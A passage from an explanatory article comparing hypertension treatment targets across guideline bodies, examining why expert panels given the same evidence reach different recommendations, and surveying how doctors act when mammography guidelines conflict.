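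A doctor who uses clinic readings to reach SPRINT's target will prescribe more drugs than the trial's doctors did. If the clinic reads 10 points high, a patient recorded at 119 would measure about 109 by SPRINT's method, well below the average in the trial's intensive group. The extra drugs increase the risk of fainting and kidney injury, and no trial has shown that they provide additional benefit.

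But the same conversion weakens the editorial's case against a target of under 130. A clinic reading of 130 would correspond to about 120 in SPRINT, almost exactly what the intensive group achieved. Measurement is therefore a strong objection to aiming for under 120 in an ordinary clinic, but a much weaker one to aiming for under 130. Doctors can't simply subtract 10 from every reading, because the gap differs from patient to patient, and for nearly a fifth of SPRINT participants the clinic reading was no higher than the trial reading.

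### The 2017 guideline and the family physicians' refusal

The cardiology societies published their replacement for JNC 7 in 2017, with nine partner organizations. They lowered the threshold for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80. They relied heavily on SPRINT but set a treatment target of under 130/80 instead of adopting the trial's. They recommended this target firmly for people with cardiovascular disease or a 10-year risk of at least 10%, and called it reasonable for people at lower risk. The new definition covered about 46% of American adults, compared with 32% under the old one, according to *The 2025 AHA/ACC hypertension guidelines*. Many of the people newly classified as hypertensive were to start with changes in diet and exercise, not drugs.

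The AAFP was not involved in writing the guideline and declined to endorse it that December. Lin, a family physician who helped write the AAFP's own later guideline, says that primary care groups turned down a place on the panel because of concerns about its methods and conflicts of interest. The JNC 8 co-chair complains instead that guidelines are written for primary care without inviting it as an equal partner.

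In its list of guidelines it has rejected, AAFP gives several reasons:

- The panel made more than 100 recommendations but commissioned a systematic review on only four questions, and the review did not assess the harms of a lower target.
- The panel gave SPRINT great weight and played down other trials.
- The panel recommended using a risk calculator to decide who gets drugs, with no evidence that this improves outcomes.
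- The chair of SPRINT's steering committee also chaired the guideline panel, and the societies screened members for ties to industry but not for intellectual conflicts of interest.

The last objection is persuasive, since a researcher who has spent years on a trial is poorly placed to judge how far others should rely on it. But doctors on the other side had commitments too. LeFevre, who wrote the 2018 editorial defending more cautious targets, had sat on the JNC 8 panel and was on the AAFP's science advisory panel, although according to an editor's note he had no part in the AAFP's decision.

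The AAFP also had a competing guideline. In January 2017, it and the American College of Physicians had jointly advised treating adults aged 60 and over to a systolic pressure under 150, with under 140 as an option for people with a past stroke or high cardiovascular risk. ACP (2017) presented the guideline as a comparison of the benefits and harms of higher and lower targets. Both organizations already had SPRINT's results when they issued it.

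### The targets now

The AAFP's own 2022 guideline strongly recommends a target of under 140/90 for adults of every age with hypertension, and suggests that doctors consider under 135/85 to prevent heart attacks (AAFP, 2022). Its panel found that the lower target did not reduce deaths or strokes. Sarah Coles, who chaired the panel, estimated that it prevented about four heart attacks per 1,000 people, while Lin's figure of one per 137 people treated for 3.7 years works out to about seven per 1,000. With the lower target, about 30 more people per 1,000 had side effects such as fainting or low blood pressure, and patients took one more drug on average.

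Europe's specialty societies have also diverged. The European Society of Hypertension (ESH) and the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) wrote joint guidelines from 2003 to 2018, then issued separate ones in 2023 (ESH) and 2024 (ESC). Both still define hypertension as 140/90 or above. According to *The "Lower Is Better" Debate in Hypertension Management*, the ESC aims for 120 to 129 systolic in most adults and relaxes this for people who are frail, 85 or older, or prone to dizziness on standing. The ESH loosens the target from age 65 and advises doctors not to aim below 120 at all, a point that European kidney specialists highlighted in a 2026 commentary.

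In August 2025 the American cardiology societies (AHA/ACC) replaced their 2017 guideline. The new guideline still defines high blood pressure as 130/80 or above and sets a target of under 130/80 for all adults, with allowances for people in institutional care, people with a limited life expectancy and pregnant women. It also encourages doctors to aim for a systolic pressure below 120. *Implications of the 2025 AHA/ACC high blood pressure guidelines* points out that the guideline now also recommends drugs for lower-risk adults between 130/80 and 140/90 if three to six months of healthier habits fail to bring the pressure down.

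The table lists the main targets and applies them to a 72-year-old without diabetes or kidney disease whose treated pressure is 138/84. NICE is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, the British government's guideline body, and ISH is the International Society of Hypertension.

| Guideline | Age 45 | Age 72 | Age 85 | Is 138/84 at target at 72? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JNC 8 panel (2014) | Under 140/90 | Under 150/90 | Under 150/90 | Yes |
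| ACP and AAFP (2017) | Not covered | Under 150 systolic | Under 150 systolic | Yes |
| AAFP (2022) | Under 140/90 | Under 140/90 | Under 140/90 | Yes |
| NICE (2019, updated 2023) | Under 140/90 | Under 140/90 | Under 150/90 | Yes |
| ISH (2020) | Under 130/80 | Under 140/90 | Under 140/90 | Yes |
| ESH (2023) | Under 130/80 | Under 140/80 | 140–150 systolic | Systolic yes, diastolic no |
| ESC (2024) | 120–129, under 80 diastolic | 120–129, under 80 diastolic | Looser, such as under 140/90 | No |
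| AHA/ACC (2025) | Under 130/80 | Under 130/80 | Under 130/80 | No |

The ESH row follows Flacco and colleagues, who record under 130/80 as the society's ideal up to age 79, not its standard target. Ebell and Slawson list under 130/80 as the society's target for that age.

A family doctor who follows the AAFP would not change this patient's drugs. A cardiologist who follows the 2025 American guideline would consider the patient's blood pressure too high by at least 8 points systolic and 4 diastolic, and would probably add a drug. If the patient resembles SPRINT's participants, more intensive treatment would probably lower the chance of dying over the next three years or so by about 1.2 percentage points and raise the chance of acute kidney injury by about 1.6 points. Many people would accept that trade, but others would not want another daily pill for it.

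The doctors should measure the patient's pressure again before making either decision. If the 138/84 came from a hurried reading over a sleeve, the SPRINT procedure might give about 128/74, which meets every target in the table for a 72-year-old. The doctors could then disagree only about whether to lower the systolic pressure below 120. If careful readings still give 138/84, measurement error doesn't explain their disagreement.

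The AAFP's own advice is not fully consistent either. On its *Hypertension and cardiovascular disease* page, it lists its 2022 guideline alongside its joint guideline with ACP, which it reaffirmed the same year, and states that it still endorses JNC 8. A 72-year-old with a blood pressure of 145/85 is above the 2022 target but meets the targets in the other two guidelines.

### The case for each side

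Cardiologists argue that risk rises with blood pressure even when it is well below 140, that older people have the most to gain because they have the most heart attacks and strokes, and that SPRINT tested a low target directly and found fewer deaths. A later trial, BPROAD, repeated the design in more than 12,000 people with type 2 diabetes, whom SPRINT had excluded. The intensive group reached a median systolic pressure of 118, and the standard group reached 135. The intensive group had three fewer cardiovascular events per 1,000 people per year, or about 13 fewer per 1,000 over the trial's 4.2 years. Of the individual outcomes, only stroke fell significantly.

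Ebell and Slawson reply that the trials as a whole show much less benefit than SPRINT alone. They cite a 2020 review by Cochrane, an international group that pools medical studies, of 11 randomized trials with 38,688 patients. The review found that a lower target led to only small and mostly nonsignificant reductions in cardiovascular events and deaths. Symptomatic low blood pressure or fainting occurred in 9.8% of people assigned to a lower target, 3 percentage points more than with a standard target. Ebell and Slawson also doubt BPROAD's safety record, because only eight of the 6,414 people in its intensive group (0.12%) had symptomatic low blood pressure, a rate 78 times lower than Cochrane's. Cochrane's figure includes fainting, but that could hardly explain such a large gap, and BPROAD probably missed many milder episodes.

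Ebell and Slawson's case is weaker on the benefits. They write that the Cochrane review's only significant benefit was three fewer strokes per 1,000 people, while the AAFP's 2022 panel, which worked from the same review, reported fewer heart attacks and no effect on strokes. They cannot both be right, although either way the benefit is three or four people in 1,000. The AAFP's lower target was only 135/85. Trials with targets a little below 140 would probably show less benefit than SPRINT, which had a target below 120, so the pooled result does not refute SPRINT.

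The disagreement therefore depends on whether to believe SPRINT or the pooled trials, and on how widely to apply SPRINT's results. The cardiologists have a good case for people over 50 at high risk, provided their blood pressure is measured properly. Their case is much weaker for the universal target, which also covers younger and healthier adults whom SPRINT never enrolled. Flacco and colleagues note that the American cardiology panels rate the strength of a recommendation separately from the quality of its evidence, so they can make a strong recommendation on weak evidence.

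Ebell and Slawson present the dispute as one between specialists and primary care, and they group the guidelines that way in their table of targets. The pattern is real but has exceptions. ISH, a specialist body, recommends the same target for a 72-year-old as the AAFP does. According to ACCP, the American clinical pharmacists' college, the partners in the 2025 guideline include the Society of General Internal Medicine, the American Geriatrics Society and the American Medical Association.

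The AAFP rejected the 2017 cardiology guideline outright but has since softened its position somewhat. In October 2025 it gave the new guideline an "Affirmation of Value", a category for guidelines that it finds useful but will not fully endorse. It objected that the panel had not clearly explained how it chose studies and formed recommendations, had not compared benefits and harms numerically, and had relied on measuring procedures that ordinary clinics would struggle to copy. It added that several recommendations did not match its own targets, which is a reason for family doctors to be careful but not evidence that the cardiologists are wrong.

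### How much do hypertension guidelines disagree?

Two studies have counted. Alper, Price and colleagues (2019), in *Consistency of Recommendations for Evaluation and Management of Hypertension*, compared eight leading guidelines in English, four of them American. Much as Yaacoub and colleagues did for chest imaging, they broke the advice into precisely matched questions, 71 in all, and coded each guideline's direction and strength. At least two guidelines addressed 68 of the questions clearly. The results were:

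| | All eight guidelines | Four American guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Questions compared | 68 | 50 |
| Same direction and strength | 22 (32%) | 15 (30%) |
| Same direction, different strength | 18 (26%) | 17 (34%) |
| Different direction | 28 (41%) | 18 (36%) |

The guidelines agreed on matters such as using the right size of cuff, taking more than one reading before diagnosing hypertension, and giving certain drugs to patients with heart failure. They disagreed on the cutoff for diagnosis, on treatment targets and on which drug to try first. Leaving out any one guideline made little difference to the amount of disagreement, so the cardiologists' 2017 document was not its sole cause. Three members of Finland's hypertension panel, who did not know the results, rated 48 of the questions as highly important, and the guidelines differed in direction on 17 of those (35%).

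The 41% is somewhat inflated because the researchers counted a question as inconsistent if some guidelines gave advice and others found the evidence insufficient, unless at least 80% agreed. When they dropped the "insufficient" ratings, the share of questions on which guidelines differed in direction fell to 37%.

Philip, Beaney and colleagues (2021), in *Variation in hypertension clinical practice guidelines*, compared 48 guidelines from 45 countries and territories, published between 2010 and May 2020, and found far more agreement. Of the 46 that gave a target for uncomplicated hypertension, 40 (87%) chose under 140/90 and four (9%) chose under 130/80. The other two were Egypt's, which chose under 150/95, and that of Kiribati, a small Pacific nation, which chose under 160 systolic. Fourteen of the 27 guidelines published from 2016 on discussed SPRINT, but only the American cardiologists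 lowered the threshold for diagnosis because of it.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure agreement differently. If seven guidelines recommend a target and an eighth recommends against it, Alper and colleagues count the question as inconsistent, while the method of Philip and colleagues gives 88% agreement. Most of the world's guideline bodies had settled on 140/90, and the disagreement came from a few influential societies. Guidelines agreed less about older patients. Twenty-two of the 48 set a separate target for them, most often under 150/90, with the starting age ranging from 55 to 80. Philip and colleagues' search ended before the European cardiologists' 2024 guideline and the American one of 2025, so the 87% is probably lower now.

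## Why do panels that read the same evidence reach different advice?

The panels that disagree about mammograms read largely the same trials, and every American panel that has set a blood pressure target since 2015 has had SPRINT's results. But each panel still has to decide exactly what question to ask, which studies to admit, how to weigh benefits against harms and how firmly to word its advice. Panel members also bring their own training, experience with their own patients and sometimes financial interests. Researchers have tried to measure how much each of these factors matters, usually by comparing finished guidelines and occasionally by running panels as experiments.

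### A different question or population

Two recommendations that look opposed may answer different questions, so a fair comparison has to check for that before it looks for differences of judgment. Yaacoub and colleagues set out a method for doing this in their study of chest imaging for COVID-19:

1. Choose a reference guideline, in their case the WHO's, and collect every recommendation from other bodies that seems to cover the same ground.
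2. Break each recommendation into its parts, such as the population and the intervention.
3. Compare the parts one by one. If any part differs outright, drop the pair. If a part is only broader or narrower, keep the pair as a partial match.
4. Compare the direction and strength of the pairs that remain.
5. Look for the reason behind each remaining difference.

If two recommendations address only partly the same question, they may differ because the panels wrote for different populations, since a panel writing for a higher-risk group can justify firmer advice. If they address exactly the same question, the difference must come from how the panels reached their decisions. They may have considered different factors (one may have thought about feasibility and the other not), used different evidence on the same factor, or judged the same evidence differently.

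For chest imaging, the last step failed because the panels published too little of their reasoning. The median guideline scored 4 out of 100 for the rigor of its development and 0 for editorial independence. The method can separate real conflicts from false ones, but it can explain the real ones only when panels publish their reasons.

The USPSTF and ACP both explain the reasons for their mammogram advice, and they address the same women, so a comparison of the two can move almost directly to how each panel turned the evidence into advice.

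### Different studies, or different readings of them

Panels that ask the same question may still rely on different studies. *Contemporaneous International Asthma Guidelines Present Differing Recommendations* (Gupta, Paolucci and colleagues, 2016) compared three guidelines from 2012, one Canadian, one British and one from the Global Initiative for Asthma (GINA), an international group. All three started patients on the same kind of reliever inhaler and then added an inhaled steroid, but the British panel advised higher steroid doses. At the third step of treatment, the British and GINA panels allowed patients to use a single combination inhaler for both prevention and quick relief. The Canadian panel found too little evidence for this and reserved it for the fourth step.

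Gupta and colleagues conclude that the panels differed mainly in how they selected and interpreted the research. On each panel, just two to four members did this work. Only the British group had defined rules for including and excluding studies, and only the Canadians specified which outcomes they considered. Access to newer studies does not fully explain the differences. The British search of the literature ended in December 2009 and GINA's in June 2012. The Canadians cited ten studies on the third and fourth steps that were published after the British search ended, though GINA could have found them. But the three panels cited different studies even among those published before December 2009, which all of them could have found.

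The panels also had different rules for reaching a decision. GINA sought consensus across its full committee, the British sought unanimity within a small working group, and the Canadians took a majority vote. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier study by Paul Shekelle's team in which the members and the literature stayed the same and only the method of combining them changed. The recommendations still differed in important ways, and informal consensus on controversial points produced vague statements that everyone could accept. In the asthma case, several people sat on both the GINA panel and one of the others, but the advice still differed. Gupta and colleagues worked from published documents and did not watch the meetings, so they can only infer which of these differences mattered.

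Members of the same panel may disagree about what counts as evidence. For *The process of developing evidence-based guidance in medicine and public health* (2013), Atkins, Smith and colleagues interviewed 39 members of three groups that wrote guidance for Britain's NICE. Some used "evidence" to mean randomized trials. Others included the experience of clinicians and patients, and one health professional said that "expert opinion, patient opinion's all evidence actually". The chairs spoke more about scientific evidence, while patients and other service users spoke more about experience.

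The members also disagreed about what recommendations are for. In the interviews, 22 remarks favored ambitious advice that would push the health system to change, and 24 favored advice that doctors could follow at once. A panel that mostly holds the first view will probably recommend things that a panel with the second view would leave out, even if both read the same trials.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

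Guideline bodies also have different rules for handling poor evidence. The USPSTF issues an I statement, while the American cardiology societies can still make a strong recommendation. In *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) counted how often those societies and the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) make strong recommendations on poor evidence.

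Yao and colleagues call a recommendation "discordant" when it is strong but rests on low-quality evidence, even if every guideline body agrees on it. Yaacoub and colleagues use the same word for disagreement between bodies.

The societies label each recommendation as either evidence-based or consensus-based, which means it relies on expert opinion. Yao and colleagues compared the two kinds among the 908 recommendations that rested on low-quality evidence. They also checked whether each strong recommendation fitted one of five situations in which methodologists accept strong advice on weak evidence, such as when a patient is likely to die without a treatment that might help.

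| Recommendations resting on low-quality evidence | Consensus-based | Evidence-based | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology: strong | 115 of 200 (58%) | 117 of 304 (38%) | 2.1 (1.5 to 3.1) |
| Cardiology: strong with no accepted justification | 111 of 200 (56%) | 95 of 304 (31%) | 2.6 (1.7 to 3.7) |
| Cancer: strong | 92 of 292 (32%) | 30 of 112 (27%) | 2.9 (1.1 to 7.8) |
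| Cancer: strong with no accepted justification | 72 of 292 (25%) | 10 of 112 (9%) | 5.1 (1.6 to 16.0) |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the consensus approach produced more of these recommendations. The cardiology results are solid. The third row is less certain, since 32% and 27% are close and the raw counts give an odds ratio of only about 1.3. The 2.9 comes from a statistical model that accounts for the grouping of recommendations within guidelines, and its interval is wide. The societies also use consensus mostly when research is scarce, so the two columns cover different medical questions.

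The strong consensus recommendations leaned heavily toward doing something. In cardiology, 113 of the 115 favored an intervention and two advised against one.

Yao and colleagues did not compare one body's advice with another's, so they cannot say how many conflicts these habits cause. But their counts imply that 232 of the cardiologists' 715 strong recommendations, or about a third, rest on low-quality evidence. That share is within the 30% to 50% range that *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* gives for some earlier international studies. A stricter panel that read the same research would have to make a weaker recommendation or none, so the two bodies would give conflicting advice even if they agreed about every study. Something like this is behind the family physicians' objection to a blood pressure target of under 130/80 for everyone.

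### Identical data, two panels

The cleanest comparison of real guidelines concerns irritable bowel syndrome, a common condition that causes abdominal pain and altered bowel habits. The American College of Gastroenterology and the Canadian Association of Gastroenterology updated their guidelines at the same time, and Paul Moayyedi was lead methodologist for both. The two panels used identical data from his systematic reviews and the same system for grading evidence. They met within a week of each other, and neither knew what the other had discussed.

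The panels differed in who sat on them. The American panel had ten gastroenterologists. The Canadian panel had six, along with two general practitioners, a psychologist, a psychiatrist, a methodologist and a patient. Moayyedi, Marsiglio and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Engagement and Multidisciplinary Involvement Has an Impact on Clinical Guideline Development*, counted 14 statements on which the panels gave the same or similar advice and one on which they disagreed. Another 10 statements appeared only in the Canadian guideline and 5 only in the American one.

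The panels split on rifaximin, an antibiotic that stays mostly in the gut. Both worried about its modest effect, its price and the risk of antibiotic resistance, but the Americans suggested it for patients without constipation and the Canadians made no recommendation either way. The patient on the Canadian panel had pointed out that people take antibiotics for infections, so prescribing one would signal to patients that they had an infectious disease. The general practitioners found this argument persuasive, and the American panel never discussed it.

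The count of one split slightly understates how much the panels disagreed. The Americans recommended lubiprostone, a drug for constipation, while the Canadians only suggested it, which is a weaker recommendation under the grading system. The Americans also included relaxation therapy among the treatments they suggested, while the Canadians declined to recommend for or against it. Moayyedi and colleagues count both cases as agreement. If a difference in strength counts as a conflict, the panels conflicted on at least three points, though they still agreed on most of what they both addressed.

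Moayyedi and colleagues believe that the patient and the wider mix of doctors improved the Canadian guideline. Their evidence is thin. Ten Canadian panel members answered a survey and all valued the mix, but people who have just finished a long project together tend to speak well of it. Moayyedi and the patient also co-wrote the paper. Some of the differences arose because each country had a drug that the other's patients could not get, not because of who sat on the panels.

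They also cite one other comparison, about brain scans for amyloid in people with or at risk of dementia, as a case in which patients changed a panel's recommendations. But *Impact of patient involvement on clinical practice guideline development* reports that the researchers ran one group with patient representatives and one with physicians alone, and compared the questions each group proposed for the guideline. This design could show that patients change what a panel asks, but the researchers did not go on to compare recommendations.

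### Who sits on the panel

*An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007) describes a research program in England in which researchers chose the members of 16 panels, with 135 general practitioners and 42 mental health professionals in all. Half of the panels contained only general practitioners and half were mixed. Half of the 16 received a systematic review of the research. Half assumed the National Health Service's real resources and half assumed ideal ones. Each combination had two panels, so the researchers could separate the effects of the three factors.

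The panels considered four treatments for chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome: two kinds of behavioral therapy, brief psychodynamic therapy, and antidepressants. Each member privately rated how appropriate a treatment was in 64 scenarios, from 1 to 9. Each panel then met, saw how its ratings were spread, discussed each scenario and rated it again in private.

In the main results, published in 2004, the panels' ratings agreed with the research evidence in 51% of 192 scenarios. Agreement was more likely when the panel had the literature review, when it consisted only of general practitioners, and when the evidence fitted what clinicians already believed. The 51% is not a fair estimate for guidelines in general, because the researchers deliberately picked conditions that British doctors often treated in ways the research did not support.

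Profession made the largest difference to individual ratings. For chronic fatigue syndrome, general practitioners rated cognitive behavioral therapy about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did, and rated antidepressants about 0.3 points higher. Discussion narrowed the spread somewhat, moving a member who started one point from the panel's median about 0.3 points toward it. Only 6.8% of the people invited to the meetings took part, so the members were probably more interested in the topic than most of their colleagues.

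Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2005), in *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement*, measured how far members of the same 16 panels stood from their panel's median. Neither the mix of professions, the literature review nor the assumed resources made a significant difference to that distance. A panel's membership can therefore shift its conclusion without visibly increasing disagreement among its members, so even when a panel is confident and united, its unity may depend partly on who was invited.

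Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments*, found that practitioners who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than those who do not. They found little general evidence that any other characteristic of panel members affects their judgments. Eccles, Grimshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, report that panels from several disciplines gave more conservative recommendations than panels from one discipline in all five studies that compared them. Most guideline experts therefore favor mixed panels. But conservative recommendations aren't necessarily correct, and in the English experiment the judgments of general practitioner panels agreed more closely with the research than those of mixed panels. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, a review of methods for the WHO, also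 notes that knowing that composition matters isn't enough to determine which composition is best.

The pattern appears in mammography guidelines. *Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines* (Norris, Burda and colleagues, 2012) examined 12 guidelines that covered average-risk women aged 40 to 49. They were published between January 2005 and June 2011 and had 178 physician authors. In the table, P is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work.

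| | Eight guidelines that recommended routine screening | Four that did not | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels with a radiologist | 5 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 0.05 |
| Primary care physicians as a share of authors | 38% | 90% | 0.01 |

The result for radiologists gets the most attention but is the weaker of the two. If radiologists had been assigned at random to five of the 12 panels, all five would have been among the eight pro-screening panels about 7% of the time. Norris and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 6.05, but the confidence interval started at 0.57 and had no upper limit (P = 0.14), so the data are compatible with a huge effect or none.

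The difference in primary care authors is statistically firmer, but it does not show that the panels' membership caused their advice. A radiologists' society naturally fills its panels with radiologists, and it may have favored early screening before any panel met. *Follow-up care for men with prostate cancer* reports that guidelines recommending follow-up by specialists were more likely to come from panels made up only of those specialists, a similar pattern with the same weakness.

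### Conflicts of interest

A panel member's specialty is itself a kind of interest, because a doctor who performs a test earns money and standing from it. Most research on conflicts of interest has instead counted payments from drug and device companies, which are easier to trace.

Industry payments explain very little of the disagreement over mammography. *Do payouts influence mammography guidelines?*, by Yee, describes a 2019 study in which Tyler Combs's team at Oklahoma State University looked up 43 authors of seven guidelines in a federal database of industry payments. Two thirds had received nothing. Five (12%) had received more than $5,000 from one company in one year, and only one of those five (2% of the 43) was paid in connection with a product used in mammography. Among authors of the American College of Radiology's guideline for average-risk women, 13% had received any payment,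 compared with 36% of the USPSTF's authors and 43% of the American Cancer Society's. The team called financial conflicts "equally rare" among authors who favored more screening and those who favored less.

The study included so few authors that it could easily have missed a modest difference. Its database records what companies pay doctors but not what radiologists earn from reading mammograms, which is the financial interest their critics usually mean. Combs's team added that insurers, who save money when women have fewer tests, could in theory influence the more cautious panels, but the team had no evidence that this had happened.

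Across medicine, the effect of payments is probably real but modest. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) pooled four studies of 86 guidelines. Guidelines with financial conflicts were 26% more likely to favor the drug or device, but the confidence interval ran from 7% less likely to 69% more likely. Adding advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews left the estimate at 26% and narrowed the interval to between 9% and 44%. In 15 of the review's 21 studies, the documents compared could have differed in other ways, such as covering different drugs. The review also includes one study of specialty interests, which covered 12 mammography guidelines. Those with a radiologist as an author were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, but the interval again included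 no effect (0.92 to 4.77 times as likely).

Intellectual conflicts are much more common than payments and harder to remove. In mammography, Norris and colleagues found that a panel was more likely to recommend routine screening if its lead author had published more on breast disease in recent years (P = 0.02). *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines* reports that 71% of the clinical experts on those panels had at least one intellectual conflict, such as having written a study, an editorial or an earlier guideline. The figure was 14% among methodologists. A guideline body that barred everyone with such a conflict would lose most of the people who know the subject best.

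Some bodies let members with conflicts of interest join the discussion but not vote. The American College of Physicians' *Conflicts of Interest Management* (2019) describes a committee member who had published on risk factors for breast cancer. ACP let her discuss its breast screening guidance but not write it or vote on it. This limits a member's formal power, but a respected expert can still influence the other members without a vote.

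### Costs

Cost was a likely cause of one conflict in Canada. In 2003 the Canadian Diabetes Association's expert committee recommended insulin glargine, a new long-acting insulin, over the older generic kind for some patients. In 2005 the Common Drug Review, which advises the provinces on which drugs their public plans should list, recommended against listing it. *Guideline Standardisation, Cost Effectiveness, Industry Needs and Conflict of Interest* reports that both groups had evaluated virtually the same evidence, from about 20 randomized trials. But the association was advising doctors on the best treatment, while the review was advising the governments that would pay for the drug.

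There is much less evidence that cost explains disagreement between clinical panels. The USPSTF does not consider cost in its grades. Gupta and colleagues found that none of the three asthma guidelines explicitly considered it, and in the English experiment, whether a panel assumed real or ideal resources did not affect its agreement with the research. Panel members may still think about cost without writing it down. Both irritable bowel panels worried about the price of rifaximin.

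### How much does each cause explain?

Apparent conflicts arise most often because panels address different questions. This excluded about half of the recommendations on chest imaging from comparison, and 15 of the 30 statements on irritable bowel syndrome had no counterpart in the other guideline. When the questions match, panels probably disagree mainly because they weigh benefits and harms differently and have different rules for turning weak evidence into advice. Members' specialties clearly influence how they weigh benefits and harms. The irritable bowel panels suggest that this influence is limited when the data and method are the same, but one pair of panels on one disease is little evidence of how limited it is. Industry payments and costs seem to explain little of the American disputes over mammograms and blood pressure.

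These shares are rough because the causes usually occur together. A specialty society picks the question, the panel members and the grading rules, so comparing its guideline with another body's doesn't show which choice led to the different advice. The experiments can separate the causes, but they used volunteers who rated scenarios and had no insurers, journalists or colleagues waiting for the result. No study has changed one cause at a time in an ongoing dispute, such as when to start mammograms.

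Chance also plays a part that few of the studies measured. Atkins and colleagues mention an observational study in which two panels of clinicians made recommendations on the same heart tests and reached only moderate agreement. If two ordinary panels differ that much, some conflicts between guideline bodies may result only from who happened to be on each panel. None of these designs can show which panel was right, since that would require a correct answer to compare them with.

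## What do doctors do when guidelines conflict?

A doctor who sees a healthy woman of 42 has to decide whether to recommend a mammogram, even though guideline panels disagree. The most direct evidence on how American doctors choose is a national survey from 2016, when the advice for women in their forties was about as divided as it is now. Radhakrishnan, Nowak and colleagues (2017) mailed questionnaires to a random sample of 2,000 physicians for *Physician Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations Following Guideline Changes*. Of the 1,665 who were eligible, 871 (52.3%) replied. About a quarter of them were gynecologists, and the rest were family physicians, general practitioners and internists. The researchers asked whether each doctor typically recommended routine mammograms to women with no family history of breast cancer and no earlier breast problems, and whose guidelines the doctor trusted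 most.

| Guideline body trusted most | Share of doctors | Recommend at 40–44 | Recommend at 45–49 | Recommend at 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) | 26.0% | 92.9% | 95.6% | 78.3% |
| American Cancer Society | 23.8% | 86.5% | 94.7% | 73.4% |
| USPSTF | 22.9% | 60.8% | 72.4% | 44.2% |
| All respondents | 100% | 81% | 88% | 67% |

The remaining 27% named another body or none. By subtraction, about 82% of them recommended mammograms at ages 40 to 44, close to the overall figure. Of the doctors who recommended screening at that age, 62.9% recommended it every year.

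### Does trust explain practice?

In 2016 ACOG advised yearly mammograms from 40, the American Cancer Society left the choice to the woman until 45, and the USPSTF gave screening from 40 to 49 a C grade. In a survey by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, doctors who trusted ACOG were the most likely to recommend mammograms to women aged 40 to 44, followed by those who trusted the American Cancer Society and then those who trusted the USPSTF. The gap between the first and last groups was 32 percentage points. The survey can't show that doctors follow the guideline body they trust, because it compared recommendations with trust and, separately, with specialty, without adjusting either comparison for the other. Gynecologists recommended mammograms more often than other doctors at every age, and many of the doctors who trusted ACOG were presumably gynecologists. Doctors may also trust the organization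 that agrees with what they already do.

An earlier survey gives some support to these doubts. Yasmeen, Romano and colleagues (2012), in *Screening mammography beliefs and recommendations*, surveyed primary care doctors between June and December 2009, and for most of that time the USPSTF still recommended mammograms from 40. Among gynecologists, 94% often or always recommended mammograms to women in their forties, compared with 84% of family physicians and 81% of internists. Only 25% of gynecologists called the USPSTF's guidelines extremely influential, compared with 53% of family physicians and 47% of internists. So the specialties already differed in what they recommended and whose guidelines they followed before the panel's downgrade. The percentages are rough because only 5.7% of the invited doctors completed the survey.

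Specialty probably doesn't account for the whole 32-point gap in 2016, though, because gynecologists were only 10 to 13 points ahead of the other doctors in 2009. Loyalty to a trusted guideline doesn't account for all of it either. The American Cancer Society did not advise every woman of 40 to 44 to have a mammogram, yet 86.5% of the doctors who trusted it most did, as did 60.8% of those who trusted the USPSTF. Some of these doctors may have discussed the decision with each patient and usually ended up in favor, but the researchers did not ask about that.

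Deborah Grady and Rita Redberg, two physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, responded to the survey in an editorial. Radiology Business notes that Redberg also edited the journal that published the survey. According to Yee, in *'Inexplicably,' doctors support breast screening at 40*, they called the findings "dispiriting" and considered the USPSTF's guidelines the most transparent and the freest of conflicts of interest. They wrote that doctors "inexplicably" trusted other guidelines more, though the respondents might not have been typical.

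Grady and Redberg's complaint about trust is weaker than it sounds, because ACOG's three-point lead over the USPSTF could be due to chance in a sample of 871. Their point about who answered is better, since internists were less likely to reply than gynecologists and also recommended mammograms less often. But even if the doctors who did not reply recommended mammograms only as often as those who trusted the USPSTF, about 71% of all the doctors would still recommend them for women aged 40 to 44. Grady and Redberg also wrote that some physicians were "inaccurately advising women that mammograms at age 40 can save lives", but the USPSTF's own statement at the time said that mammograms in the forties may reduce deaths from breast cancer, though by less than at older ages.

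There seems to be no newer survey of which body's guidelines American doctors trust most. The answers would probably be different now, because the USPSTF has recommended mammograms from age 40 since 2024, while ACP has leaned against this. The nearest recent study is German and concerns heart disease. In *Evaluation of clinical guideline implementations for cardiovascular diseases by German general practitioners*, 13.3% of respondents said they always implemented guideline recommendations, more than two thirds said they did so frequently, and about half cited a lack of practical relevance as an obstacle. These results show general goodwill toward guidelines, but not what doctors do when two guidelines disagree.

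### How doctors cope

The best-documented response is for doctors to follow their own specialty's guidelines. *Guidelines matter for breast screening referrals*, by Yee, describes how John Scheel's team at the University of Washington studied doctors' referrals through a national survey of office visits instead of asking doctors about them. The team examined 6,496 preventive visits by women 40 and over between 2007 and 2012, a period that included the USPSTF's downgrade. Mammogram referrals fell from 230 to 128 per 1,000 visits among family physicians and from 135 to 79 among internists, whose societies had moved to recommending a mammogram every two years from age 50. Referrals did not change significantly among gynecologists, whose college still advised starting at 40.

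The pattern by age complicates this result, because referrals fell least among women in their forties, the group for whom the advice on starting had changed. They fell most among women 75 and over, followed by women 50 to 74. A switch from yearly to two-yearly mammograms could explain the fall at 50 to 74, and the USPSTF's doubts about screening past 74 could explain the fall among the oldest. The small change among women in their forties fits the 2016 survey, in which most doctors still recommended mammograms at that age. Perhaps doctors find it easier to order a test less often than to stop offering it to a whole age group.

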